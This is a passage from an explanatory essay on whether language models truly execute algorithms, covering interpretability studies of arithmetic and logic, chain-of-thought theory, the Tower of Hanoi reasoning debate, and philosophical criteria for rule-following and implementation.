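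On harder problems, the truth values in the facts kept influencing the answer into the late layers. The correlation between difficulty and this late influence averaged 0.45 across the eight combinations of model and prompt order. The researchers suggest that a model returns to the facts when it cannot compress them into a single forward pass of information.

Finally, the researchers sorted influential attention heads into those that mark boundaries between clauses, those that gather information within a part of the prompt, and those that retrieve truth values. In Qwen3-14B, removing the 64 strongest retrieval heads shifted the measure by −0.74, while removing 64 random heads from outside the selected group shifted it by +0.04. This confirms that the selected heads matter on new prompts, but because the researchers had chosen them for the damage their removal did, the gap would be much the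 same if their functional labels were wrong. In Llama, removing heads from any of the three groups lowered accuracy to the same level, and in Mistral even removing random heads did serious harm.

### Staged procedure or set of cues

Chen and colleagues' mechanism is best described as a staged procedure for moving information. They found when the MLPs matter but not what the MLPs compute, so nobody knows how these models perform the logical operation itself, such as getting from "A is true" and "B is false" to the value of "¬A or ¬B". Two variables have only four combinations of truth values, so a memorised four-row table would work as well as a general rule.

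Two-step problems should separate these possibilities, but many of them can be answered without the first step. In one of Chen and colleagues' templates, C depends on A and B, the prompt gives D as true, and the question is whether "C or D" is true. The answer is true whatever C is. If the benchmark sets D at random, about half of the two-step problems have this kind of shortcut.

The accuracy figures also suggest that Qwen3-8B relies partly on something other than rules. When the facts come before the expression, it gets 98.7% right on problems built on "A or ¬A" but 64.0% on problems built on "A and ¬A", although both take the same steps to evaluate. Putting the expression first lowers its overall accuracy from 87.0% to 74.2%, even though the order of premises is irrelevant in logic. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of such errors, reports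 that sensitivity to order is common in language models.

### How this differs from the arithmetic evidence

The arithmetic studies found partial rules in individual neurons and showed that removing those neurons worsens performance on the problems the rules apply to. By contrast, most evidence that models use cues in logic tasks is behavioural. Zhang and colleagues inferred BERT's cues from test scores, without locating a unit that counts rules, and Aoki and colleagues inferred cues from the sentences that models chose. Song and colleagues note that researchers typically assess reasoning this way.

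In arithmetic, the MLPs had larger effects than the attention heads, whereas in *A Implies B* only the first MLP had a noticeable effect. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. Given "226 − 68 =", the model has to produce an answer, "158", that isn't in the prompt. But the first word of the proof is a letter already in the prompt, as is the C that completes a syllogism. Attention heads are well suited to finding and copying such a letter. In Chen and colleagues' problems, the model has to work out a truth value, and disrupting the MLPs harms performance.

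Studies of logic tasks have therefore found orderly circuits in some models and reliance on surface cues in others, but they rarely look for both in the same model. Kim and colleagues come closest, having found a circuit that works well on letters and less well on real words. Chen and colleagues analysed only prompts that a model got right in both versions, which were about 75% of the fact-first prompts for Qwen3, 38% for Llama and 35% for Mistral. A model guessing at random would get both versions right a quarter of the time, so the Llama and Mistral sets may include many lucky guesses. As in the arithmetic studies, this selection also leaves out failures, including any that a misleading cue caused.

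## Chaining heuristics through written steps

A model that answers immediately makes one pass through a fixed number of layers, while a model that first writes intermediate text, called a chain of thought, makes a new pass for every token, and each pass takes in everything written so far. To solve 226 − 68, it could write "16 − 8 = 8, borrow 1", then "11 − 6 = 5, borrow 1", then the remaining 1. Each line needs only one small subtraction. Every column of every subtraction is one of 200 cases, because there are ten possible top digits, ten bottom digits, and either a borrow or no borrow from the previous column.

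A table of those 200 cases, or a bag of heuristics that happens to be right on all of them, could therefore subtract whole numbers of any length, provided that the model also finds the right digits and stops in the right place. Either becomes part of a general procedure for subtraction once the model writes down the results, though neither is one by itself. Writing would also help with Othello. Othello-GPT has too few layers to follow a game move by move, but a model that wrote out the board after every move would only have to make one update at a time.

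Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare the model to a person in a room with a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory resets, and in each interval the person can read the board and add one word. If S_k is the text after k new tokens and M is the model, then

S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

where ⊕ means adding the new token to the end. Models do keep some internal values from earlier passes to save time, but they could recompute all of these from the text. The text is therefore the only thing that carries information from one pass to the next, which makes it the state of the computation.

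### What written steps add in theory

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied arithmetic expressions with brackets, in which every result is the remainder after division by a fixed prime number. With the prime 7, the written steps for solving (2 + 3) × 4 − 6 are 5 × 4 − 6, then 6 − 6, then 0. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot give the answer directly for expressions of every length, unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in the length. The proof assumes that circuits of fixed depth cannot do everything that slightly deeper circuits can (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹), which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

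Feng and colleagues proved that a network with five layers of five attention heads can evaluate an arithmetic expression by writing out the steps, at a width that does not depend on the expression's length. Each token goes back in as input, so the chain of dependent operations grows with the text while the network stays the same size. They built the network from a few simple operations, including copying a value from an earlier position, averaging, and looking up a result in a table. Together, these operations execute a general algorithm through the written steps.

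How many steps a model must write depends on the problem. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) compared what a transformer can compute with different numbers of written steps on an input of length n. If the number grows only with the logarithm of n, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to n, the model can simulate any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads its input one symbol at a time. With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Their proof shows that a transformer writing t tokens can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, an abstract computer that follows a small table of rules.

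The claim that a model of fixed depth can carry out computations of any length needs some qualification. Merrill and Sabharwal's model uses an idealised form of attention, and its internal numbers need more digits as the text gets longer. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), where the weights can take only three values, the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the longest computation allowed. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025) keeps both size and precision fixed, but the number of tokens per simulated step grows with the memory the Turing machine uses. Real models can also take in only a limited amount of text.

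These theorems concern what transformers could do with suitable weights, but training may not find such weights, as BERT's failure on the logic problems suggests. When Feng and colleagues trained transformers on their tasks, models that had to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while models trained on written solutions learned the tasks and also did well on longer inputs. The theorems also don't specify an input length at which a direct answer must fail. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) notes that the limit in a related theorem applies only to astronomically long inputs. The theorems therefore do little to explain why a particular model fails on a short problem.

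### Decoding shifted letters

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, used shift ciphers to test what procedure models carry out when they write steps. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, "CAT" becomes "FDW", and decoding means moving each letter back three places. A shift of 13 takes the most moves to decode, because the alphabet has 26 letters and larger shifts are quicker to decode by moving forward. It is also by far the most common shift in online text, since people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. Because the most familiar shift also takes the most moves, researchers can separate the effect of familiarity from the effect of ease.

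GPT-4 was asked to decode seven-letter strings encrypted with a shift cipher, from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw", at all 25 shifts. Without written steps, it got almost nothing right at most shifts. When it wrote one line per letter, its accuracy averaged 32%. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so a system that applied the rule should have been nearly perfect on letters too.

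Three things affected GPT-4's accuracy. It was more accurate when the answer was a probable word. It also did better at a shift of 13 than the difficulty of that shift would predict, which the researchers attribute to memorisation. Apart from that peak, accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, as it would if each additional move added another chance of a mistake. A statistical model that included all three found a significant effect for each. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar trends.

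The letters that GPT-4 wrote did not always determine its answer. In one example, it might write S, T, A, Z and then answer "STAY". From the researchers' counts for 100 strings of each kind, one can work out how often the written letters were all correct and how often the final answer was:

| Shift | Correct answer is | Written letters correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a common word | 26 | 53 |
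| 4 | nonsense | 21 | 8 |
| 13 | a common word | 16 | 70 |
| 13 | nonsense | 16 | 26 |

At a shift of 13, the letters in the model's written steps were right equally often for words and nonsense, but its final answers were right far more often for words. The letters were also right less often at 13 than at 4, as the step-counting account predicts, so the advantage of the common shift does not come from the written steps. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that at 13 the model may reach the answer in two ways, through its own text and directly from the coded word.

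The written text still mattered. When the researchers told GPT-4 to think of each letter but write an asterisk instead, its performance dropped to about the level it had reached without written steps.

### Noisy steps or limited heuristics?

Prabhakar and colleagues treat the fall in accuracy with larger shifts as a sign of genuine, though noisy, reasoning. But GPT-4 does not write down the moves they count. It writes one line per letter, so the three or twelve moves would have to happen inside the network while it produces that line.

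A sceptic can explain the same curve with heuristics. GPT-4 may have learned rules such as "E comes before F", which it can combine only a few times before the result becomes unreliable. But if it applies such a rule repeatedly, passing through each letter on the way, it is carrying out an algorithm made of heuristics, with errors, so this is hardly a rival explanation. It would be a real alternative if GPT-4 had a separate set of associations for each shift, such as "F at a shift of 5 gives A", that happened to be weaker for larger shifts, because GPT-4 would then not be going through a sequence of steps in which it could make mistakes.

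One pattern in the errors suggests some kind of structure. At a shift of 20, decoding means going back 20 letters or forward 6, and GPT-4 often went back 6, which is the right distance in the wrong direction. Weak associations would not obviously produce that mistake, but a model could also make it by estimating distance and direction with separate heuristics and combining them badly. The study examined only outputs, and choosing between these explanations would require looking inside the model for the letters between F and A.

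### The Apple puzzle study

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple examined much longer written solutions in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They tested models trained to write long chains of thought, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles whose size they could vary. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 255 for eight disks.

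In every puzzle, accuracy fell to near zero beyond some size. For the Tower of Hanoi, this began at seven or eight disks. The models also wrote less as they approached that point, although they had not reached their output limit.

In another condition, the prompt included the algorithm. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm moves the upper n − 1 disks out of the way, moves the largest, and puts the others back on top, applying the same method to each smaller stack. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble executing steps as well as finding a solution. That is a fair reading for the Tower of Hanoi, where the algorithm fixes every move. It is less convincing for Checker Jumping, the second puzzle they tried, because the supplied algorithm tries possible moves and backtracks when they fail, so following it still involves a search.

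Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with ten disks, but before move 50 with twelve. Under the supplied algorithm, the first 1,023 moves for twelve disks are the complete solution for ten, so the model failed in the larger puzzle on moves it had got right in the smaller one. If it had been executing the algorithm with occasional slips, those slips should have been about equally likely at the same moves in both puzzles.

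### Objections and a replication

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025), who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argued that the experiment was at fault. The study had counted models as failing River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three. In Tower of Hanoi, a complete list of moves can exceed the output limit. At about ten tokens per move, thirteen disks need some 82,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. Models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to avoid a long answer. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that solves the puzzle with fifteen disks, several models succeeded, though he ran too few trials to draw firm statistical conclusions.

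Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the impossible puzzles and all Towers of Hanoi with more than twelve disks. They replied that the failures start well within the token limit, and by Lawsen's estimate eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. The first error at that size typically comes around move 40 or 50. Switching off random sampling in DeepSeek-R1 did not prevent the collapse.

The program test does not settle the dispute, because writing an algorithm is a different task from executing it. Many textbooks contain programs for the Tower of Hanoi, so a model could reproduce one without being able to follow it for 255 moves. The program test and the condition with the supplied algorithm do show that the right method was available to the models, but the failures cast doubt on whether they could keep following it.

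In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) separated some of these explanations by testing Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long outputs, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the current position. The model still began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, however, it succeeded with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four, and struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three. So a puzzle with 200 moves can be easier than a short one with few valid solutions.

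These results all come from 2025 models. In Quanta Magazine's 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck calls the Apple results "wrong" and blames a training quirk in now-obsolete models. He says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards "do not suffer from this issue". The essay gives no test results for this claim, though Bubeck says it would be interesting to repeat the experiments. If he is right, the collapse came from how companies trained those models and not from a general limit of chaining steps, which would fit the expressivity theorems.

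### Approximate retrieval and steps that do little

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, explains the role of written steps differently. His working hypothesis, he told Quanta Magazine, is that these models perform "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. The steps add words to the context that make a suitable continuation more likely. He compares them to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the words themselves barely matter. On this view, models usually have not learned the algorithm, and the Apple puzzles showed the limits of imitating written solutions.

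Several findings support him. In 2025 his group replaced correct written steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and performance on a formal reasoning task did not drop. Researchers at New York University reported in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of readable steps. A 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30% to 60% of the steps open reasoning models wrote on maths questions had "minimal causal impact" on the answer, and that removing half of them hardly reduced accuracy.

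Dots improved performance, but asterisks left GPT-4 no better than if it had written nothing. Prabhakar and colleagues attribute the difference to training, because models can learn to use contentless tokens but GPT-4 had not. Even for a model that has learned to use them, dots cannot store intermediate results for later passes. Levy and colleagues note that each additional token gives a transformer a little more computing capacity, whatever its content. That capacity allows more computation in parallel, whereas the theorems about long chains depend on the tokens' content.

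A step with little effect on the answer may also be a repetition or a check. If a model works out 11 − 6 = 5 and then verifies it, deleting the check does not change the answer when the result was right. The finding that half the steps are dispensable therefore does not show whether the other half carry out a procedure. It does show that one cannot identify the procedure by treating every written sentence as a stage in it.

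Levy and colleagues explain how a model can need text to reach an answer even if the text doesn't describe how it did so. They use the Catalan numbers, a sequence that starts 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and in which each number is calculated from all the earlier ones. A program that writes the sequence needs the numbers it has already written to calculate the next, but the list doesn't reveal the formula. A second program could add 10 to each number when writing it and subtract 10 when reading it back. Its text would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which would mislead a human reader but work equally well for the program. Claude's mistaken account of its own addition is a milder example of text that doesn't match the computation behind it.

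Kambhampati's evidence is strong against the view that written steps report the model's reasoning, but weaker against the view that the model uses them to reason. His hypothesis predicts that success depends on how closely a problem resembles the training text, even when the procedure stays the same. GPT-4's results on shift ciphers only partly support this prediction, because the number of moves had a separate effect.

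### New mathematics

In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine reports that the model solved it in a single attempt. Bubeck says that it used only its chain of thought, with no proof-checking software, and that it reasons as a human would. Other results rely on such software, including those from Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which uses the proof checker Lean.

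Nobody had solved the problem before, so the model cannot have retrieved the whole proof. Kambhampati's version of the retrieval account still allows a model to combine fragments of many solutions. The difficulty for his account is that the fragments of a proof have to follow from one another. If retrieval reliably supplies a next step that follows, or the model reliably discards one that doesn't, then on those problems the process functions as a rule of inference, whatever the mechanism.

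The result is weaker evidence about whether single steps come from general rules or from heuristics. Mathematicians also find proofs by following hunches and abandon many attempts. A model could choose its steps by heuristics, as the models Saparov and He studied appeared to do, and still reach a correct proof if it checked them well enough. Succeeding over many steps requires errors to be rare or recoverable, but not the exact repetition that the Tower of Hanoi demands, so a model might solve research problems and still lose track of the disks in that puzzle.

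Outsiders can't examine how the proof came about, because OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the chain of thought, which two experts prepared using another OpenAI model. With access to the original text and the model, they could change a written step and observe the effect, as activation patching does with internal values. In the subtraction above, one could change the line "11 − 6 = 5" to "11 − 6 = 4" and let the model continue. If it answers 148, it is using the written digit as the procedure requires. If it answers 158 without comment, it has another way of getting the answer, as GPT-4 seemed to have for the common cipher.

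## What it takes for a system to execute an algorithm

Changing a step in a model's written reasoning shows whether its answer depends on that step. To execute an algorithm internally, a network needs the same kind of dependence between its unwritten states. Philosophers have argued for decades about what this dependence requires, and interpretability researchers now face many of the same difficulties.

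### Same answers from different procedures

Producing the right outputs is not enough to show that a system executes a particular algorithm. In 1981, Block imagined a machine whose programmers had stored every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour, a huge but finite number. Whenever a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. Block concluded that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster and that any intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers.

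One objection is that nobody could build such a machine because there are too many possible conversations, but this doesn't apply to small arithmetic. At two bytes per answer, the complete table for subtraction up to 1,000 takes up about a megabyte, and a system that looked up its answers there would subtract without ever borrowing.

In his 1984 book *Computation and Cognition*, Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. Counting backwards and subtracting in columns give the same answers through different steps, so they are only weakly equivalent and take different amounts of work. Someone who counts back should answer 226 − 9 faster than 226 − 15, while someone who uses columns should find 226 − 15 easier because it needs no borrowing. Two systems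 can be strongly equivalent even if they are made of different physical materials. In a passage quoted in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025), Fodor and Pylyshyn treat the algorithm and its representations as the psychological hypothesis, and how a system physically implements them as irrelevant to that hypothesis.

A transformer that answers immediately passes every problem through the same layers, so its response times are weak evidence of how it computes an answer. Its errors can be more informative. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends mapping where a model breaks down and looking for the behavioural "signatures" of particular algorithms. GPT-J's sums are often wrong by exactly ten, which is one such signature because adding on circles would produce that error.

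### Fitting a rule and following it

In 1970 the philosopher W. V. Quine distinguished behaviour that fits a rule from behaviour guided by it. Behaviour fits a rule if it conforms to it, whatever the cause, as the planets' motion fits Kepler's laws. Quine thought a rule guides someone only if they know it and can state it. He was criticising linguists who credit speakers with unconscious rules of grammar. Two grammars can allow the same sentences, so a speaker's behaviour fits both, and Quine doubted that it made sense to say the speaker was unconsciously using one rather than the other. Noam Chomsky held that rules can be at work in the minds of people who cannot state them.

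The ability to state a rule is a poor test of whether a machine executes it. A pocket calculator executes an algorithm without being able to state one, and Claude 3.5 Haiku explains carrying when asked how it adds but doesn't use it. For networks, the useful notion is a rule that the system encodes in a way that causes its behaviour, a notion Quine distrusted. Researchers can look for such a rule by changing the network's internal states. Reasoning may require more, such as taking the premises to support the conclusion, but executing an algorithm does not.

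### Plus and quus

In his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke asks what makes it true that someone is following one rule and not another. He defines a function called "quus". If x and y are both below 57, x quus y is x + y, and otherwise it is 5. In his example, a person who has never added a number as large as 57 answers 125 to 68 + 57. A sceptic claims that the person has always meant quus by "plus" and should have answered 5, and every earlier sum fits both functions.

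The blog post *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* gives a similar example, which it credits to Wittgenstein. A child continues the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 with 111 because she is listing the solutions of (x − 1)(x − 3)(x − 5)(x − 7)(x − 111) = 0.

Kripke argues that we can't answer the sceptic by saying that the person was disposed all along to answer 125. Dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime. People are also disposed to make mistakes. If dispositions determined which function a person was computing, someone who regularly forgets to carry would be correctly computing a strange function, and nobody could add incorrectly.

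The same problem arises for Llama3-8B, which gets 96% of subtractions right. If that rate holds for all 45,451 problems with operands up to 300, the model could be described as subtracting with errors, or as perfectly computing a function that differs from subtraction on about 1,800 of them. Kripke considers using the designer's intentions to decide what counts as a malfunction in an ordinary machine, but nobody designed Llama3-8B's subtraction, and its training rewarded predicting text.

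The blog post argues that tests like those teachers give children and engineers run on chips provide enough assurance for everyday purposes, even if they do not refute the sceptic. But scores alone are a weak test. In an experiment the post cites, OpenAI's o1-mini multiplied four-digit numbers perfectly but got only 69.2% right when multiplying six-digit by eight-digit numbers. A nine-year-old who managed the four-digit problems would pass, and adults also make mistakes on the longer ones. Teachers therefore ask to see the working. A model's written steps may not show how it got the answer, so the author turns to mechanistic analysis, but doubts that it works yet for the large models people use.

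### Triviality arguments

Looking inside a system helps only if there is some standard for matching its physical states to an algorithm's steps. Suppose column subtraction on 226 − 68 goes through three states, "8, borrow", "5, borrow" and "1". Someone could apply these labels, in order, to the exact physical condition of a brick wall at three successive moments. Under this labelling, the wall has gone through the steps of column subtraction.

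Hilary Putnam gave a general version of this argument in 1988, claiming that every ordinary physical system realises every finite automaton, an abstract machine that steps through a fixed set of states. John Searle wrote in the early 1990s that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecules in it had the right structure. If they are right, it is true but uninformative to say that a network executes an algorithm.

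David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the labels fit only the one run that happened. For a system to implement column subtraction, it must also be true that, given 226 − 64, it would have gone into the state "2, no borrow", and nothing about the wall makes this true. That requirement is not enough, because Chalmers showed that anything containing a clock and a dial would still implement every automaton that takes no input. He therefore also required the system's state to divide into parts. In column subtraction, the digit and the borrow mark would each need their own physical part, and the parts would have to affect one another as the algorithm specifies.

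### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, develop this idea into a formal test. They describe the algorithm and the network each as a causal model, meaning a set of variables and a rule for how each one depends on others. One map, τ, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. Another, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The two models match if

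τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every allowed intervention i, where L_i is the network after the intervention and H_ω(i) is the algorithm after the corresponding one. Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same outcome as intervening on the algorithm and running that.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the equation alone does not specify where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, assigns each variable a separate group of the network's units.

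Here is a small case, simplified from an example by Geiger and colleagues. The input is four numbers, each 0 or 1, and the question is whether the two pairs are alike in being matched or unmatched. The algorithm has two intermediate variables. B₁ records whether the first pair matches, B₂ records whether the second does, and the answer is yes if B₁ and B₂ agree. The network has four hidden units:

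h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

It outputs y = |(h₁ + h₂) − (h₃ + h₄)|, and y = 0 means yes. The hypothesis is that h₁ and h₂ together play the role of B₁, and h₃ and h₄ the role of B₂. To test it, one runs the network on one input and gives h₃ and h₄ the values they have on another:

| Run | B₁ | B₂ | Algorithm's answer | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | y | Network's answer |
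|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, 1, 0, 1 | match | no match | no | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | no |
| Input 0, 1, 0, 0 | no match | match | no | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | no |
| First input, with B₂ from the second | match | match | yes | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes |

This is activation patching with the output predicted in advance. Both original answers are no, so the yes cannot come from copying the second input's answer. The 16 possible inputs form 256 ordered pairs, and the hypothesis must hold for all of them, whether B₁ or B₂ is swapped.

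A lookup table with one unit per input, each promoting its stored answer, would fail the test. Both inputs in the example have "no" stored, and mixing two units that promote "no" does not reliably produce a "yes". The test therefore distinguishes two systems that give the same answer to every input.

In trained networks, an algorithm's variables rarely correspond to separate groups of neurons. In earlier work, Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on a version of this task and found no groups of neurons that matched B₁ and B₂. They did find a match after rotating the space of activations, that is, describing the network's state along new axes, each a weighted mixture of neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore allow this kind of translation before matching the variables. Whether the network counts as executing the algorithm then depends on which translations are allowed.

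### When the map does the work

If any translation is allowed, the test becomes empty again. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, every algorithm for a task then matches every network that solves that task. The inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Each layer must keep enough information to identify the input, and for each possible output it must have some state that produces it. The network must also be large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

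The theorem's assumptions suggest how this is possible. If the internal state identifies the input, a sufficiently complicated map can in effect work out what the algorithm would output after an intervention and choose a network state that produces that output. The calculation is then in the map, much as the wall's subtraction was in the labels. Geiger and colleagues read the theorem as a stronger version of the old triviality argument, because it defeats even a test that includes causes and counterfactuals.

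Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on a language task, with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm determines the order of the two names and picks one accordingly. With flexible nonlinear maps, swaps in Pythia models with random weights produced the algorithm's answer 100% of the time. These maps also worked on small trained models that could not do the task. With maps restricted to rotations and similar linear changes of axes, the match became close only in the fully trained model and roughly followed the model's accuracy.

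That last result supports allowing only linear maps. Geiger and colleagues add that they know of no case in which a pretrained language model stores a causal variable nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear view for this task but say they cannot justify it formally, and some small networks do store information nonlinearly.

Another restriction is that a map must work on cases it was not fitted to. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps failed when tested on names absent from their training data. Geiger and colleagues put most weight on this kind of generalisation. Their example is a child who can compare pairs of shapes and faces. If the child really uses B₁ and B₂, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also succeed with arrows. Geiger and colleagues would call even a contrived match an implementation in a minimal sense, because it lets someone control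 the system, but they deny that it explains much, because it does not predict what the system will do next.

They take a similar view of systems that execute an algorithm imperfectly. Suppose a network matches the algorithm above except on one input, where it treats two different items as the same. A more complicated algorithm would match the network exactly, but the simpler one may still explain it better, especially if a larger system treats the odd answer as an error and tends to correct it. This gives researchers a reason to say that a model subtracts with errors, though Kripke's sceptic would not accept a preference for simple explanations as the fact he asked for about which function is being computed.

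### A carry that the model does not use

Restricting maps to linear ones does not fully remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show how a linear map can produce a false match on addition problems. They looked for a carrying step in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets 99.1% of two-digit sums right. If the model carries, replacing the carry value in 27 + 64 = 91 with the one from 18 + 11 = 29, which has no carry, should change the answer to 81.

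The researchers could not find a carry variable using rotations alone. They found a candidate with a slightly more flexible linear map, which worked best in layer 20, but further tests indicated that the model was not using it. One direction in the model's activations differs between sums that carry and sums that do not, and another, at right angles to it, raises or lowers the answer by ten. The map had combined the two, so information about carrying pushed the answer up or down. The researchers could also use the carrying direction to shift answers by amounts other than ten, which no carrying procedure would do.

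Removing both directions from the model lowered its accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random pairs of directions. The small drop is strong evidence that the model doesn't normally rely on these directions, but it isn't proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. The model could also represent carrying nonlinearly, which this test doesn't rule out. Still, a successful swap isn't enough to establish a step of an algorithm, because the step must also matter when nobody is intervening.

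### Can everything be a bag of heuristics?

Descriptions in terms of heuristics have the opposite problem. Some interpretability researchers favour a "heuristics hypothesis", on which everything a language model does comes from simple learned rules, with each layer's results feeding the rules in later layers. Supporters concede that, with enough rules, any computation can be described this way. A pocket calculator consists of logic gates, each of which applies a simple local rule. A lookup table has one rule per entry. Even column subtraction can be written as 200 small rules. Because the hypothesis fits all of these, it cannot count against any account of how a model subtracts.

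Supporters reply that the hypothesis predicts that people will be able to understand the rules once researchers find them. That prediction could fail, but it doesn't follow from the hypothesis. A computer made of billions of logic gates is hard to understand even though each gate is simple. Stricter versions of the hypothesis could limit how many earlier rules each rule depends on, or how many different ways the model uses each rule. Such limits would make the hypothesis testable, but they could also make it false.

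Nikankin and colleagues' claim about arithmetic is more specific, and their knockout experiments could have contradicted it. Calling a model a "bag of heuristics" is also informative if the term rules out a shared intermediate result. If the term is used more loosely, a model that adds by rotation is a bag of heuristics too.

Williams and colleagues argue that a network need not have a single true decomposition, and that researchers should judge descriptions by how well they support prediction, intervention and causal understanding. On this view, the same model can be a collection of heuristic neurons at one level and an adding procedure at another. Some descriptions still fail by these standards, such as the description of Llama 3.1 8B as carrying digits when it adds.

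### Applying the criteria to arithmetic

These arguments suggest three requirements for saying that a model executes a particular algorithm. First, the model must have internal states that represent the algorithm's intermediate values. Second, the model must rely on those states in normal operation, and changing them must change the answer in the way the algorithm implies, including on inputs that were not used to find the states. Third, the description of the procedure must be much shorter than a table of cases, because otherwise the table itself would qualify. Each requirement is a matter of degree, and no one has set a threshold.

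There is little evidence that the models studied so far use column addition. The only carry variable that Sutter, Yao and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B is barely necessary to the model, and the features Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59 include no carrying step.

Rotation does better, at least for part of the computation. The state that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B represents the sum and usually has the predicted effect when moved from one task to another. It also matters in normal operation, since addition mostly fails without the neurons that write it. The description is short, because a few circles with fixed periods cover all the sums tested. Researchers still cannot explain how later layers turn the sum into an answer, or why turning the circles at their natural size has no effect. The evidence supports saying that the model executes an approximate algorithm for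 producing the sum, but not yet for the whole path from question to answer.

The case that the heuristic neurons in Llama3-8B execute an algorithm is weakest on intermediate values. Some neurons seem to pass features to later ones, but nobody has traced the connection. Interventions have given mixed results. Switching off a heuristic mainly reduces accuracy on the problems it applies to, which shows that the model depends on the heuristic but doesn't predict the model's new answer. Du and colleagues predicted new answers when they changed single digits, but they succeeded much less often in the hundreds place than in the ones place.

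The subtraction circuit uses 3,200 top neurons for 45,451 problems, or one neuron for about every 14 problems. That ratio overstates how much shorter the circuit's description is than a table, because describing a neuron means giving its condition, the numbers it promotes and how strongly it promotes them, which takes more than a table entry. Nikankin and colleagues tested operands only up to 300, so testing larger ones could show whether the rules are general. If the same neurons also handled subtraction up to 1,000, there would be one for about every 157 problems, and the case for a general procedure would be much stronger. If each new range of numbers needed its own neurons, the collection would be growing the way a table does.

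## Systematicity: the classical test and how heuristic ensembles fare on it

Nobody knows whether the neurons that subtract small numbers would also subtract larger ones. This is a version of a question that Fodor and Pylyshyn raised about neural networks in 1988, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They argued that human abilities come in related groups, and that nothing about a network would make its abilities related. They were criticizing connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with networks of simple connected units. Today's language models descend from it.

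### The 1988 argument

Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity, and they point out that it would be surprising if people learned English from an enormous phrase book. A student can learn one page of a phrase book without learning the next, so some students would know one of the two sentences and not the other. The same holds for thoughts and inferences, on their view. The argument runs as follows:

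1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John, and anyone who can infer P from "P and Q and R" can infer P from "P and Q".
2. This regularity needs an explanation, and the explanation must name a mechanism that produces systematic minds.
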